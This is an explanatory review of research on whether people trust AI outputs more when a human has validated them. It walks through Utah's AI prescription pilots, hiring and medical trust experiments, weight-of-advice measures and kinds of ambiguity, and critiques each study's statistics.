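# Whether people trust AI outputs more when a human has validated them, and how ambiguity changes the answer

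## What is human validation of AI, and how is trust in it measured?

Human validation of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person, the validator, checks what an AI system has produced and approves, corrects or rejects it before it takes effect. Hospitals use validators for treatment plans and prescriptions, employers for hiring recommendations, and publishers for machine-written text. Sometimes the law requires a validator, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems, and sometimes an organisation adds one in the hope that the public will trust the result more. Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly tested this idea through experiments in which they show people the same output or decision, vary the account of who made or checked it, and compare the responses.

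*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two short-staffed hospitals that use the same AI tool, DocBot, to write treatment plans. AutoMedica uses the plans as DocBot wrote them, while doctors at BetterTogether review the plans and may change them. Patients seem likely to trust BetterTogether more, but this depends a good deal on details the description leaves out: how carefully the doctors review the plans, whether they can overrule DocBot, whether the alternative is a doctor who uses no AI, and whether "trust" means a feeling or showing up for treatment.

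### What the human does

Utah suspends some licensing rules so that companies can test AI services. One of them, Doctronic, uses an AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing describes the pilot's three phases in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the first, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the physician reviews every renewal soon after it has gone out. In the third, physicians review a random sample. In all three, the AI has to pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. Only the first phase is human validation of every output, because only then can a person stop each renewal before it takes effect, but a company could truthfully tell patients in any phase that physicians oversee the system.

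A second Utah pilot lets an AI prescribe acne creams. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, reviews the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then spot-checks at least 10% each month. Every prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. Patient 50 and patient 5,000 would therefore receive much the same document, but a doctor would have checked patient 50's prescription in advance, and there is perhaps a one in ten chance that a doctor would ever check patient 5,000's. A third pilot most resembles DocBot. Its AI drafts home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and licensed physical therapists review the plans in the initial phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With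 New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

These physicians and therapists all see the AI's answer before forming their own, or at least nothing prevents it. A stricter arrangement makes the human commit to a judgement first. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) calls this a two-step workflow, as opposed to a one-step workflow, where the AI's suggestion is visible from the start. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a procedure in which a human and an AI judge separately, and a second human breaks the tie if they disagree. In-Mind's article supposes that an AI called DocBot is right 90% of the time and doctors 80%. The first doctor and DocBot are then both right in 72% of cases. The tie-breaker adds 6.4% where only the first doctor was right and 14.4% where only DocBot was, for a total of 92.8%, slightly better than DocBot alone. This assumes that everyone's errors are independent,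 but they seldom are because hard cases tend to be hard for everybody, so the real gain would be smaller.

At the far end, the human does the work and the AI helps. Spillner and colleagues, following an earlier classification, distinguish an AI that advises a human decision-maker, a human who supervises an AI's decisions, and a partnership of equals. A person with an AI advisor may defer too much and ignore their own sound hunch, while a supervisor of an accurate AI may interfere too much and override correct answers. Experimenters nonetheless group "a doctor assisted by AI" with "an AI supervised by a doctor", although a result obtained with one description may not hold for the other.

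### Two comparisons that look like one

In the hybrid condition, participants learn that a human and an AI were both involved. Researchers can compare it with an AI-alone condition, where participants learn that an AI produced the output with no human check, or with a human-alone condition, where they learn that a person did the work without AI.

Researchers can compare trust in hybrid output with trust in AI-only output to test whether validation helps, or with trust in human-only output to test whether AI still lowers trust once a human is involved. Suppose that patients rate their trust in a treatment plan on a seven-point scale and, in this invented example, give the AI-only plan 4.0, the hybrid plan 4.8 and the human-only plan 5.5. These ratings would support both the claim that a doctor's review raises trust in AI and the claim that AI lowers trust in doctors.

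Many experiments include only one of the two comparisons. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) compared AI-only decisions with decisions that a human made with an AI's help. Without a human-alone group, its data can show whether the human adds trust but not whether people would have preferred to leave the AI out. A study without an AI-alone group can't show whether the validator adds trust, because if its hybrid plan scores below the human one, the validator may have had no effect or may have recovered most of a much larger loss of trust.

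### Trust, reliance, fairness and legitimacy

Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) surveyed 83 papers for *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* and found that only 22 defined trust, in 11 different ways. The most common definition, which they adopt, comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who studied trust in automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone who trusts must therefore have something to lose and expect things to go well. For example, a patient with a serious illness can trust a doctor if they expect a risky treatment to work. If the illness is mild and the treatment harmless, Vereschak and colleagues would call the patient's attitude confidence instead. This is a problem for the experimental literature, because most people who rate a hypothetical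 treatment plan online have nothing to lose whatever they answer.

Reliance is what people do, such as whether they follow the advice, take the drug or choose the AI's option. It doesn't always match trust. Vereschak and colleagues point out that a patient may trust a doctor's suggestion but be unable to pay for it, while another may follow it without trust because no other option exists. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, 298 people completed a task in which they imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with an AI's prediction to help. The researchers deliberately made four of the 15 predictions wrong. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire. The correlation between the trust they reported and how often they agreed with the AI was 0.25, so differences in one account for about 6% of the differences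 in the other. People who knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much.

Agreement is a crude measure of trust, since someone who already shared the AI's opinion can agree with it without trusting it. Heavy reliance may also be bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. So if the words "reviewed by a doctor" raise trust ratings, that doesn't show whether patients would follow more of the plans, or whether the extra plans they followed would be good ones.

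Perceived fairness is the belief that a decision, or the procedure behind it, treats people as it should. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that whoever decides has the right to do so, and that those who lose out should therefore accept the result. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may believe that the program picks good workers and still think it unfair that nobody read her letter. Or she may find the procedure fair but think a company has no right to leave such choices to software. Having a manager read the letters before rejections go out might resolve her complaint about fairness without changing her view of the program's accuracy.

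Questionnaires do not always separate perceived accuracy from perceived fairness. One of the four statements in Ashoori and Weisz's trustworthiness scale is about whether the process will produce a fair outcome for the person affected, so a human who made the process seem fairer would raise the "trust" score even if nobody thought the process was more accurate.

Measured trust also depends on whom or what people are rating. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants play a student whose academic advisor has an AI assistant for planning courses, and they answer separate trust questions about the advisor, the AI, and the two as a team. A validator could raise trust in the team without raising trust in the AI.

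### How the experiments work

Most studies of people affected by a decision use a vignette experiment, in which participants read and rate a short scenario whose details the researchers vary at random. Ashoori and Weisz, for example, wrote scenarios with seven features, each in two versions, for a total of 128 combinations. The features included who decides, whether anyone can inspect the AI's reasoning, and what is at stake. In one scenario, an AI model alone sets a convicted person's prison sentence. In another, a chef uses an AI model to help plan a customer's meals and makes the final decision. Each of 320 participants rated two scenarios on four-point scales. Because the details were assigned at random, the researchers could average over the other features and isolate the effect of who decides. The method's weakness is that participants judge only a written description. The sentence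 "The final decision will be made by the chef" doesn't specify whether the chef reads the AI's plan or just signs it.

Designs also differ in how many conditions each participant sees. In a between-subjects design, each person sees one, as in Spillner and colleagues' study, which randomly assigned people to one of four groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees all of them. This takes fewer people, because differences in temperament between participants don't affect the comparison, but it makes the contrast obvious. Someone who reads about an unchecked AI and then a checked one can guess what the researcher is testing, and may rate the check more highly than a patient who deals with only one hospital would. Ashoori and Weisz combined the two designs. Everyone saw one low-stakes and one high-stakes scenario, with the other features randomized.

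To compare results across different rating scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the mean. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ashoori and Weisz checked that people saw the stakes as intended by asking how stressful a bad outcome would be, on a scale of 1 to 7. The meal plan averaged 3.7 and the prison sentence 6.3, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.3. Dividing the difference of 2.6 by a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 gives a d of roughly 1.7, which is very large. Among Spillner and colleagues' participants who saw the AI's explanations, trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 in the two-step workflow and 3.09 in the one-step workflow. With a standard deviation of about 0.7, d is about 0.36. When two groups differ by a d of 0.5,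 a random person from the higher group would give a higher rating than a random person from the lower group about 64% of the time, so even with a medium effect the groups' ratings overlap considerably.

### Weight of advice

Where participants make the decision themselves, researchers can measure reliance more finely. The participant estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate, and may then revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

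weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 60, sees advice of 80 and settles on 65 has moved 5 of a possible 20, so their weight on the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. To test the effect of validation, researchers could give two groups the same advice, tell one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from an AI and was checked by a specialist, and compare the average weights.

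*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved, on average, 39% of the way from their first estimate towards the advice they received. This gives too much weight to their own estimate, since averaging two independent estimates is usually more accurate than relying on either one. Participants moved 32% of the way when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. If human approval of an AI output works as a sign of quality, it might produce a shift of similar size.

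The weight of advice can become very large when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator is small. For example, a first estimate of 60, advice of 61 and a final answer of 65 give a weight of 5. When people move away from the advice, the weight is negative, and researchers usually reset it to zero, which raises the average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how much the handling matters. In its forecasting task, the weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert after the researchers dropped cases with a gap under five units and limited all the ratios to between 0 and 1. Fitting a single weight to the pooled forecasts gave 0.55 for both.

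The average weight a person gives to advice can also misrepresent how they used it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, note that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In their experiment, in which 89 people judged the mix of colours in a display with a machine's help, compromise was nevertheless the most common strategy.

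The formula needs numbers, so it cannot handle a choice between surgery and physiotherapy. For such choices, Spillner and colleagues used the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the AI's choice, which was about 35%. Both measures also require the participant to have an initial opinion to revise. They therefore suit people who use AI systems better than patients and job applicants, who mostly receive decisions that someone else has already validated. About 94% of the experiments that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed involved users, while the evidence on patients' and applicants' trust consists largely of ratings.

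### Three kinds of ambiguity

A case is ambiguous when informed people could reasonably disagree about the right answer. The meaning of a validator's approval depends on the reason for the disagreement.

Sometimes the outcome is uncertain at first but becomes known later, such as whether a second-year student will graduate. Vereschak and colleagues distinguish between odds that people can estimate, such as a treatment that works in 30% of cases, and odds that nobody knows. In both cases the validator is making a forecast that people can eventually check against the outcome.

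Borderline cases are ambiguous even though the rule is clear and all the facts are known. Utah's acne pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and the app scores each face on a range from clear to severe. Two competent dermatologists may disagree about a face that falls between moderate and severe, and waiting will not reveal who was right. A panel of dermatologists could still settle the case by applying the rule together.

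Some questions have no agreed standard to apply. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deals with personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. If an AI suggests that someone should stop lending money to a brother, a human who endorses the suggestion can add wisdom, sympathy or shared values, but no later event will prove the endorsement correct.

Studies often group questions whose answers are not yet known with questions that depend on personal taste. Bailey and colleagues found that when participants knew nothing informative about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way towards advice on objective questions and 55% on "subjective or uncertain" ones. The second category includes both stock forecasts, which can later be checked, and ratings of service providers, which are a matter of taste. People seem to rely more on advice when the answer is unclear, but the 55%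 figure doesn't show which kind of unclarity is responsible.

Stakes, meaning how much a decision can harm or benefit the people it affects, are separate from ambiguity. Choosing a restaurant for a friend is ambiguous but hardly matters, while refusing to renew a drug to which the patient has a documented severe allergy matters a great deal and is not ambiguous. Experiments can easily vary both at once by accident. Ashoori and Weisz used a prison sentence as their high-stakes scenario and a meal plan as their low-stakes one, but the length of a just sentence is also far more contested than what to have for dinner. A cleaner test of ambiguity would keep the subject and the stakes fixed and vary only how clear-cut the case is, such as the same acne cream for a plainly mild case and a borderline one.

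## Do people trust AI more when a human has validated it than when it acts alone?

People usually trust AI more when a human has validated it, but the gain ranges from nothing to very large, and the biggest experiments have found the smallest gains. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Salesforce survey that asked what would increase people's trust in AI. Transparency came first with 42%, and "human validation of outputs" came second with 35%. Experiments can show whether this stated preference leads to more trust in actual outputs.

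### Verified advice about job applicants

Zysk and colleagues asked 181 people to imagine they were team leads filling a vacancy. For each of three applicants, participants rated how well the person fitted the job, saw a recommendation from an AI system called TalentMatchPro, and then gave a final rating. The researchers used these ratings to calculate the weight of advice. They had invented TalentMatchPro and written its recommendations in advance, and they gave four groups different accounts of where the recommendations came from.

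| What participants heard | People | Average weight of advice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI made the recommendation | 46 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| The AI made it and an experienced colleague verified it | 44 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| A colleague made it with the AI's help | 47 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| The AI made it after the participant set its priorities | 44 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

People almost ignored the unchecked AI, but moved a third of the way towards its recommendation when a colleague had verified it. If verification had no effect, a difference this large (0.27, or a d of about 0.5) would turn up by chance in about 1% of such experiments (p = 0.011). Because the researchers made four comparisons, they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 5% to 1.25%. Only verification passed it, while setting the AI's priorities (p = 0.023) and having a colleague use the AI (p = 0.068) did not.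 This doesn't show that verification is better than the other two arrangements. The verified group's average was only 0.08 above that of the group whose colleague had used the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The large standard deviations are a reason for caution. If every weight lay between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a group that averaged 0.06 could be at most √(0.06 × 0.94), or about 0.24. It was 0.64, which means that some participants moved away from the recommendation or far past it, and that the researchers kept those values instead of capping them. In a group of 46, one person with a weight of −3 lowers the average by almost 0.07.

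All three comparisons share the unchecked group, so if its average was low by chance, all three gains are too big. There is some reason to suspect this, because Bailey and colleagues' pooled average was 0.39, and even advisors whose descriptions suggested poor advice got 0.32. By that standard, the three groups with some human control look ordinary and the unchecked group looks unusually low. People may really dislike unchecked AI advice about applicants that much, but 46 people are too few to tell.

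The reported statistics don't quite fit the sample either. Zysk and colleagues give their overall test as F(3, 183) = 2.81. The second number in brackets should be the number of participants minus the number of groups, which is 177 for 181 people in four groups. A value of 183 implies 187 people. That happens to be the number left if the researchers dropped all seven participants they flagged for answering too fast, instead of the five they say they dropped, and kept eight others they say they excluded because their weights were undefined. Six extra people probably wouldn't change the averages much, but the verification result cleared its threshold by only 0.0015, so it could easily miss it with them included.

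Users can also validate AI outputs themselves. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people choose between a prediction from an algorithm and one from another, equally accurate participant. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could monitor and adjust its recommendation. This gain was modest, but most participants already preferred the algorithm, so there was less reluctance to overcome.

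### Shortlists from a person, a machine or both

A second pair of hiring experiments found a bigger effect on what people reported but no effect on what they did. In *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, Kares, König and colleagues (2023) asked 170 people, most of them psychology students, to imagine managing a company's human resources. They received a shortlist of 12 of the 103 applicants, which they could accept or reject. The shortlist came from a human resources employee, an automated system, or a "cooperation" between the two. In a follow-up experiment, 154 people did the same for employees who might receive a bonus.

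On a five-point scale, participants trusted the human-AI cooperation more than the automated system, with a d of 0.73 for hiring and 0.71 for bonuses. The close match between the two experiments is reassuring, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. But participants rejected similar shares of the hiring shortlists from the cooperation (37%) and the automated system (39%), and they rejected more of the cooperation's bonus shortlists (30% against 22%). Neither difference is statistically significant, and with about 50 or 60 people in each group, the experiments could easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points in either direction. Kares and colleagues therefore have evidence of an effect on reported trust but not on reliance, whereas Zysk and colleagues have evidence of an effect on reliance.

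Kares and colleagues also asked people in the hybrid condition to rate the employee and the system separately. They did not trust the system significantly more than other participants trusted a system working alone (d = 0.02 for hiring and 0.21 for bonuses). Adding a human raised trust in the arrangement but not in the system itself, so an employer who adds a reviewer might lose the whole gain once the reviewer leaves.

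Half the participants saw a shortlist in which ten of the 12 people were men, although the applicant pool was split almost evenly. The mostly male list lowered trust by about half a point, and Kares and colleagues found no sign that the source of the list changed this. When a human was involved, people might have assumed there was a good reason for the imbalance, or been angrier that nobody had noticed it, since catching such a list is one reason to have a human check. But the estimates of any such difference were uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, which is more than the whole effect of the biased list, so the experiments could only have detected a very large difference.

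The word "cooperation" also does not specify what the employee did. Participants could picture someone who went through all 103 applications or someone who clicked a button to forward the system's list. Kares and colleagues suggest that any kind of human contribution might be enough to raise trust.

### Medical advice

The medical experiments are larger, describe the human's job more fully, and find a much smaller effect. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) surveyed 634 American adults who reported having an acute or chronic illness. They were recruited in May 2020 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and each read one of three scenarios about receiving care. In one, they entered their symptoms into an AI application, which produced a diagnosis, prescriptions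 and a care plan without a physician. In another, a physician checked the AI's recommendations, discarded some of them, and made the final decision. The third was an ordinary visit to a physician.

Participants rated five statements about trust from 1 to 5, for a total between 5 and 25. The AI alone averaged 16.0, the AI with a physician 17.1 and the physician alone 18.4. The 1.1-point difference between the AI alone and the AI with a physician (d of about 0.22) wasn't significant in Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' follow-up test, which strictly guarded against false positives across every comparison among six groups. A plain comparison of the two groups, with about 210 people in each, puts the difference between 0.2 and 2.0 points, so adding a physician probably increases trust, and the gain is probably small.

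Adding a physician to the AI did not reduce people's concerns. Their summed ratings of concern about errors were 16.3 for the AI alone and 16.8 for the AI with a physician. Concern about privacy rose from 19.8 to 20.3, and concern about liability for mistakes from 21.0 to 21.4. These increases are too small to mean much, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if a validator reassured people about the machine's mistakes. A 2026 article, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, cites the experiment as evidence that the public prefers physician-led AI. The data do show a clear preference for physicians over AI, but only a slight one for supervised AI over unsupervised AI.

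Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found no gain in trust from human validation. Their first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and their second had 1,230 who were representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same four short exchanges from a digital health platform, in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and received an answer. Each participant was told that the answers came from a human physician, from an AI, or from a human and an AI together. The second experiment's attention check described the third source as "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor." That description was accurate for every group, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician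 had corrected them.

In the first experiment, people rated the "human + AI" answers as no more reliable or empathetic than the "AI" answers. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and people there were also less willing to follow advice from a doctor and AI together than advice from a doctor alone.

The first experiment had 350 people per group, so the standard error of d is about √(2/350), or 0.076, and the 95% interval extends roughly 0.15 on either side of the estimate. On reliability, the AI answers were rated 0.28 below the human ones and the "human + AI" answers 0.29 below, a difference of about 0.01. The true effect of adding a doctor to the label was therefore probably between −0.16 and +0.14. That range excludes the 0.7 from the hiring shortlists and even a conventionally small effect of 0.2, but not an effect of 0.1. If the effect were +0.14, a random person who saw the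 "human + AI" label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the "AI" label about 54% of the time.

Participants treated reviewed AI like any other AI, and inattention doesn't explain this. The "human" label raised reliability ratings by nearly 0.3 for identical text, so participants were reading and using the labels. In the second experiment, Reis and colleagues also excluded 137 people who couldn't correctly say at the end who had supposedly written the answers.

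It is less clear what people were rating. In the shortlist experiments, participants rated the source and had little else to go on, because all the candidates met the job's requirements. Reis and colleagues' participants rated the advice itself, which they could read and which was decent. A reviewer has less to add when people can judge the output themselves, or think they can. These participants were also judging answers to somebody else's questions, so they had even less at stake than people usually do in vignette experiments.

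One measure did favour the reviewed answers. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. The description for the hybrid group said that a licensed doctor reviewed all responses and could revise them. In that group 22.9% saved the link, against 18.5% in the AI group. With 410 people per group, the true difference could be anywhere from about −1 to +10 percentage points. So the experiment is much less informative about whether people would try a reviewed service than about how they would rate its advice.

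Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo tested this in an online experiment about nursing care plans, *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021). According to Reis and colleagues, people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more when assured that humans would firmly remain the decision-makers. Both groups knew that a human was involved, so the comparison measures the effect of promising that the human decides. Results may differ between studies because "human + AI" is too vague to reassure anyone. But wording can't be the whole explanation, since Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues described the physician's authority in detail and found an effect of d = 0.22, while Kares and colleagues wrote only "cooperation" and found d = 0.7.

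### Seeing one version or both

Patients who compare supervised with unsupervised AI directly favor supervision by a much wider margin than any of these groups. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 229 people waiting for CT or MRI scans at University Hospital Cologne in early 2020. Each patient rated their comfort with AI, from 1 to 5, both with and without a physician's supervision. For diagnosis, comfort averaged 3.90 with supervision and 1.64 without it, and for treatment planning 3.77 and 1.57. The paper reports a d of 1.62 for diagnosis, calculated with a method for people who answer both questions. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, as in the other experiments, gives about 2.0.

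| Experiment | Versions each person saw | Measure | Gain from human involvement (d) | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | One | Reliability of medical advice | 0.0 | ±0.15 |
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | One | Trust in a form of care | 0.2 | ±0.2 |
| Zysk and colleagues | One | Weight of advice on applicants | 0.5 | ±0.4 |
| Kares and colleagues, hiring | One | Trust in source of shortlist | 0.7 | ±0.4 |
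| Kares and colleagues, bonuses | One | Trust in source of shortlist | 0.7 | ±0.4 |
| Lennartz and colleagues | Both | Comfort with AI diagnosis | 2.0 | ±0.2 |

An obvious explanation is the within-subjects design, which shows people what the researchers are testing. Someone who rates only one version has to compare it with whatever comes to mind. For AI advice that a doctor has reviewed, that is quite possibly advice from an ordinary doctor, which would make the reviewed advice seem worse. The same advice seems much better next to advice from an AI acting alone.

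The patients' other answers fit this explanation. They rated AI's ability to make an accurate diagnosis at 3.27 out of 5, not far below the 3.91 they gave physicians. If comfort depended mainly on accuracy, their rating for AI without supervision would probably have been higher than 1.64. They may have thought AI was fairly accurate but found it unacceptable for nobody to be responsible. It's also possible that the contrast in the question widened the gap between their answers.

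*Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, a 2026 survey in Poland, asked patients whether they would trust an AI diagnosis with a physician involved, without mentioning AI acting alone. In response, 40.7% weren't sure, and only 5.9% said they would trust it fully. The Cologne patients were much more enthusiastic about this arrangement. Patients are also more enthusiastic about supervision when a conversation raises the question of who controls the AI. In the 2026 focus groups of *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all but three participants said they would choose a radiology practice that uses AI for a suspected serious neurological disease, provided that radiologists kept responsibility for the final diagnosis.

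The Cologne survey also differs from the experiments in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the design is responsible. Its respondents were real patients about to have a scan, and 63% of them had had a cancer diagnosis. About half the people who received the questionnaire didn't complete it. Respondents rated comfort, which may respond to supervision more strongly than trust does. They also answered in the first half of 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, and views of unsupervised AI have probably become less negative since. In a more recent survey of about 13,500 hospital patients in many countries, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis. None of these researchers ran a proper test, which would randomly assign some people to rate one version of a scenario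 and others to rate both.

If the explanation is right, both numbers are correct, but one applies to people who see a single version and the other to people who see both. In the example of the two hospitals that use DocBot, a patient who is simply admitted to BetterTogether, where doctors review the AI's plans, sees only one version, and the review might do little for their trust. A patient choosing between BetterTogether and AutoMedica sees both, as does a voter deciding whether the law should require a review. For them, the review might matter a great deal.

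Among the experiments in which each person saw one version, effects range from 0 to 0.7, and design can't explain the differences. The margins of error of Reis and colleagues' first experiment don't overlap with those of Kares and colleagues' two, so the differences are more than chance. Smaller experiments generally found larger effects. This is common when small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, which is a reason to discount the larger numbers somewhat. But the small experiments are also the ones about personnel decisions, in which participants played a manager who receives advice, while the large ones are about health, with participants as patients or bystanders. Nobody seems to have pooled these comparisons in a meta-analysis, and with so few experiments, one couldn't separate the effect of the experiments' size from that of their subject. As late as August 2026,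 Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, described the effect of different forms of AI support on patients' trust in joint decisions as "poorly understood."

### What a human is worth next to accuracy and cost

People who see the options side by side don't always care much whether a human is involved. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that vary on several features at once. In December 2019, they showed 2,143 UK residents pairs of systems for processing permit applications and asked which they preferred. Everyone compared five pairs of systems for work visas. Half then compared systems for parking permits that gave officials little discretion, and the other half compared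 systems for permits based on need, which gave officials a lot.

The systems differed in how much of the decision the algorithm made (100%, 75%, 50% or 25%), how often it was correct (80%, 90% or 99%), what each application cost, whether applicants could appeal, and whether people could find out how the algorithm worked. Depending on the permit, they also differed in who had built the algorithm or what happened to personal data. Horvath and colleagues combined these features at random, so they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people chose a system, averaged over the others.

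| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost is £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Human involvement clearly mattered only for visas, where it raised support by 4 percentage points. This means that roughly 54 people out of 100 would choose a system in which humans make 75% of the decision over an otherwise similar one in which they make none of it. The 3-point gain for parking permits is significant only at the 10% level. Where officials had a lot of discretion, people seemed to prefer a human share of 25%, though this result is also weak. Perhaps they didn't want officials to decide at will who needed a parking permit.

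For visas, raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90% added 8 points, so giving humans three quarters of the decision mattered to people roughly as much as 5 percentage points of accuracy. The right to appeal mattered more than twice as much as the human's share, although an appeal helps only after a bad decision.

Participants in the permit experiment probably reacted so differently from the Cologne patients because they had other information to consider. Supervision was the only difference between the two versions of the Cologne questionnaire, but in the permit experiment it was one line in a table that also gave the algorithm's accuracy. When people don't know how good a system is, they may take a human check as evidence that it's good enough, but these participants could see the error rate. Seeing both versions therefore seems to produce a very large gap mainly when the check is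 the only difference between them.

The permit experiment doesn't cleanly test validation, though. Horvath and colleagues varied the algorithm's share of the decision, and it's unclear what it means for a computer to make 75% of a visa decision. The description of every option, even the fully automated one, also began with an administrator who "processes the application." Participants could easily have imagined that administrator noticing an obvious mistake, which would make the fully automated option look less automated than it was and shrink the apparent value of human involvement.

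Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make up for a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy or the lack of a right to appeal, but they found little sign of this. People minded a £100 parking permit somewhat less when humans made 75% of the decision, but only where officials had little discretion. The researchers tested dozens of combinations, so this result may be a fluke. People disliked an algorithm that was wrong one time in five about as much whether humans made most of the decision or none of it.

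## Is AI validated by a human trusted as much as a human working without AI?

Usually it isn't. Most experiments that compare the two find that people trust a human working with AI less than a human working without it, often by about d = 0.3. One large American experiment found a gap of about 0.9. A small Dutch one found no statistically significant gap, but its results are also compatible with a gap of 0.3.

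In Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' survey of American patients, a physician's check closed a little under half of the gap in trust between AI alone and a physician alone. The remaining gap had a d of about 0.26. In Reis, Reis and Kunde's 2024 digital advice experiment, the "human + AI" label closed none of the gap.

Other researchers have mostly left out the AI-alone condition and measured how much trust doctors lose by using AI. Their participants read about a doctor who "uses" AI, not one who checks its output, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about validation.

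### Doctors who use AI

Chen and Cui recruited 1,762 Americans through Prolific, an online study platform, in June 2024 for *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* (2025). Participants imagined having moderate symptoms and thinking about seeing Doctor M, who had average experience and expertise. One group learned nothing more. The others read that Doctor M did not use AI such as ChatGPT, used it moderately, or used it extensively when evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments.

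Participants then rated how much they trusted the doctor and how likely they were to seek the doctor's help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intention to seek help averaged 0.63 for the doctor who used no AI, 0.50 when the profile didn't mention AI, 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use. Chen and Cui also compared the two groups without AI use to the two groups with it, and found that trust was lower with AI use as well. They report standardized regression coefficients of −0.40 for trust in the doctor as a professional, −0.33 for trust in the doctor as a person and −0.45 for the intention to seek help. Because the two combined groups were nearly equal in size, these coefficients can be treated as correlations and converted to d values of about 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0.

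How much AI the doctor used made little difference. Moderate use lowered the intention to seek help by 0.16 compared with a profile that didn't mention AI, and extensive use lowered it by only another 0.04. People seem to have reacted mainly to whether the doctor used AI at all, so giving the human a larger share of the work may not win back much trust. The reaction was about as strong among Democrats as among Republicans, and similar across ages, genders and levels of education, but it was weaker among people who often use AI themselves.

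In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults, also from Prolific, an invented advertisement for a family doctor (*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*). The advertisement either didn't mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | AI not mentioned | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
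|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every rating of a doctor who used AI was significantly lower than the matching rating of the doctor whose advertisement didn't mention AI. The gap in trustworthiness was d = 0.26 for administrative AI, 0.30 for diagnostic AI and 0.32 for therapeutic AI.

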